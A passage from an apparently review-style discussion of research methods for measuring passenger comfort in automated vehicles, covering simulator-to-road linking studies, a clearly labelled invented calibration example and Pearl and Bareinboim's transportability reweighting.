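Researchers can use the groups to check whether a result depends on enthusiasm, which they cannot do in many studies. But classifying volunteers does not bring in more sceptics, and Schneider and colleagues do not report how many people fell into each group. If one volunteer in ten were a Rejector, the final study would have included about three Rejectors. Researchers should set a minimum number for each group before recruiting and report each group's results separately.

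The sample of roads matters as much as the sample of people. Thirty-two passengers on one route provide 32 reactions to the same lane change, which cannot show how people react to lane changes in general. The shuttle and the car in Karlsruhe also ran the same driving software, so using both did not test whether the tools work with a different style of automation. To justify a general conclusion, researchers should test whether results from some routes and vehicles predict passengers' ratings on others.

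### A study that links the simulator to the road

Even a tool that passed all these tests would only measure how passengers experience real traffic. To find out how that differs from their experience in a simulator or virtual reality, researchers need to use the tool in both settings, with the same people and the same manoeuvres.

The Siemens simulator and track studies were closely related, but they do not establish whether the simulator predicts comfort on the track. Van Elburg and colleagues based their simulator ride on motion and scenery recorded during the track experiment that Scharringa analysed. In the simulator, adding a crossing pedestrian made the dynamic ride much less comfortable. On the track, comfort did not differ significantly between events with a crossing pedestrian and those with a stationary one. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the simulator study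 compared a crossing pedestrian with no pedestrian. The studies also had different participants, who rated comfort continuously in the simulator but on a five-point scale after each event on the track.

Bu and colleagues came closer by putting the same people in a simulator and a real car. They balanced the order of the sessions, which mattered because 14 of the 32 participants made different decisions at the crossings in their second session. But the driving differed between the two settings, as did the headset and the known human driver. Participants rated the car's performance at 4.35 out of 5 on the road and 3.42 in the simulator, where it sometimes stopped abruptly. The researchers also set no margin for how close the ratings had to be, and did not try to convert one set into the other.

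A better linking study would put the same passengers in an automated car and a moving-base simulator, a few days apart. Traffic makes every road ride different, so the simulator should replay recorded rides. These can be prepared quickly. In *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (2025), researchers prepared each participant's driving data for the simulator during the trip back from the test route. Everyone in that study drove the real car first, so they had a fresh memory of it when judging the simulator, but the order could explain part of any difference.

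In a balanced design, half the passengers would start in the simulator. They would not yet have a road ride of their own to replay, so each would get one recorded by an earlier passenger. The researchers would then match manoeuvres by measured motion and traffic. Both sessions would use the same dial or app, the same wording and the same kind of companion in the car.

The researchers would set the equivalence margin in advance, for example half a point on a ten-point scale. If the gap between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across people, they would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of demonstrating agreement when the true average gap is zero. Studies with 20 or 30 people are too small for this unless the gap varies much less from person to person.

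#### Testing a conversion on new manoeuvres

If the ratings differ systematically, researchers can try to convert simulator ratings into road ratings. They should work out the conversion from some manoeuvres and test it on others. Otherwise, they would only show that the conversion fits the data used to create it.

In the invented example below, passengers rate discomfort from 0 to 10. The first four manoeuvres give the formula road rating = 0.2 + 1.4 × simulator rating.

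| Manoeuvre (invented ratings) | Purpose | Simulator | Predicted for road | Actual on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | Fitting | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Slow bend | Fitting | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Hard braking | Fitting | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Fast bend | Fitting | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Braking for a distant cyclist | Testing | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Merging beside a lorry | Testing | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

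The formula predicts the rating for the cyclist to within 0.2 points but is wrong by 1.8 for the lorry. Hard braking and the merge both score 3.0 in the simulator but 4.3 and 6.2 on the road, so no formula based only on the simulator rating could predict both. The researchers would need to add a variable describing the situation, such as the distance to the lorry, and then test the new formula on further merges.

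Researchers should also test the formula on new passengers. Even if it works, it would apply only to manoeuvres like those in the study, which could not include a near-collision.

### When a result can be used elsewhere

Even if the linking study succeeds in one German city, a taxi operator in another country would want to know whether the result applies to its customers. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem transportability. They complain that researchers usually list everything that might go wrong with a generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would make it legitimate.

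Their simplest example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that people want to use in New York, where the population is older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, researchers can take the effect for each age group and average the effects again, using New York's mix of ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. "Do" means that the experimenters chose the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all age groups.

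The same calculation works for passengers' attitudes to AVs. Suppose gentler braking raises comfort by 0.5 points among people who like AVs and by 1.5 points among sceptics. The average gain would be 0.7 points in a study where 80% of volunteers like AVs, but 1.1 points in a city where only 40% of people do. The operator could make this correction without running another experiment, but only if the study included enough sceptics to estimate their gain and sceptics in the city react like those in the study.

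That second condition often fails when z stands in for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers record language skills instead of age. Skills may be related to age differently in the two cities, so people with equal skills may not be comparable. Previous experience of AVs could mislead researchers in the same way. Where driverless taxis are common, someone who has ridden in one may be an ordinary commuter, while elsewhere they are more likely to be an enthusiast. Adjusting for the number of previous rides could then make the prediction worse.

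The ride itself can also change z, as it does with carsickness. Suppose passengers who feel ill rate comfort at 3 and the others rate it at 6, both in the simulator and on the road. If 10% feel ill in the simulator and 40% on the road, the average rating is 5.7 in the simulator and should be 4.8 on the road. The weights must therefore reflect how many people the road ride makes ill, not how many were ill beforehand.

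Even this correction could fail if anxious people became ill more easily and also rated every ride lower. The people who felt ill in the simulator would then be mostly anxious, while those who felt ill on the road would include many calmer people, so the two groups' ratings would not be comparable.

Real danger exists only on the road and is the hardest difference to correct for. It probably affects perceived safety directly, whatever the passenger's age, attitude or health. In Pearl and Bareinboim's framework, reweighting cannot correct for a difference that acts directly on the outcome. Without further assumptions, researchers need data from the road, which a linking study would provide.

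Pearl and Bareinboim add that researchers can transport more results if they assume that certain influences do not interact. If danger lowered every safety rating by one point, for example, a simulator could still show correctly how much safer one driving style feels than another. Relative validity depends on the same assumption. The assumption may be reasonable when comparing two ways of braking on an empty road, but probably not when comparing a gentle merge with an aggressive one beside a lorry, because danger is likely to matter more in the aggressive merge.
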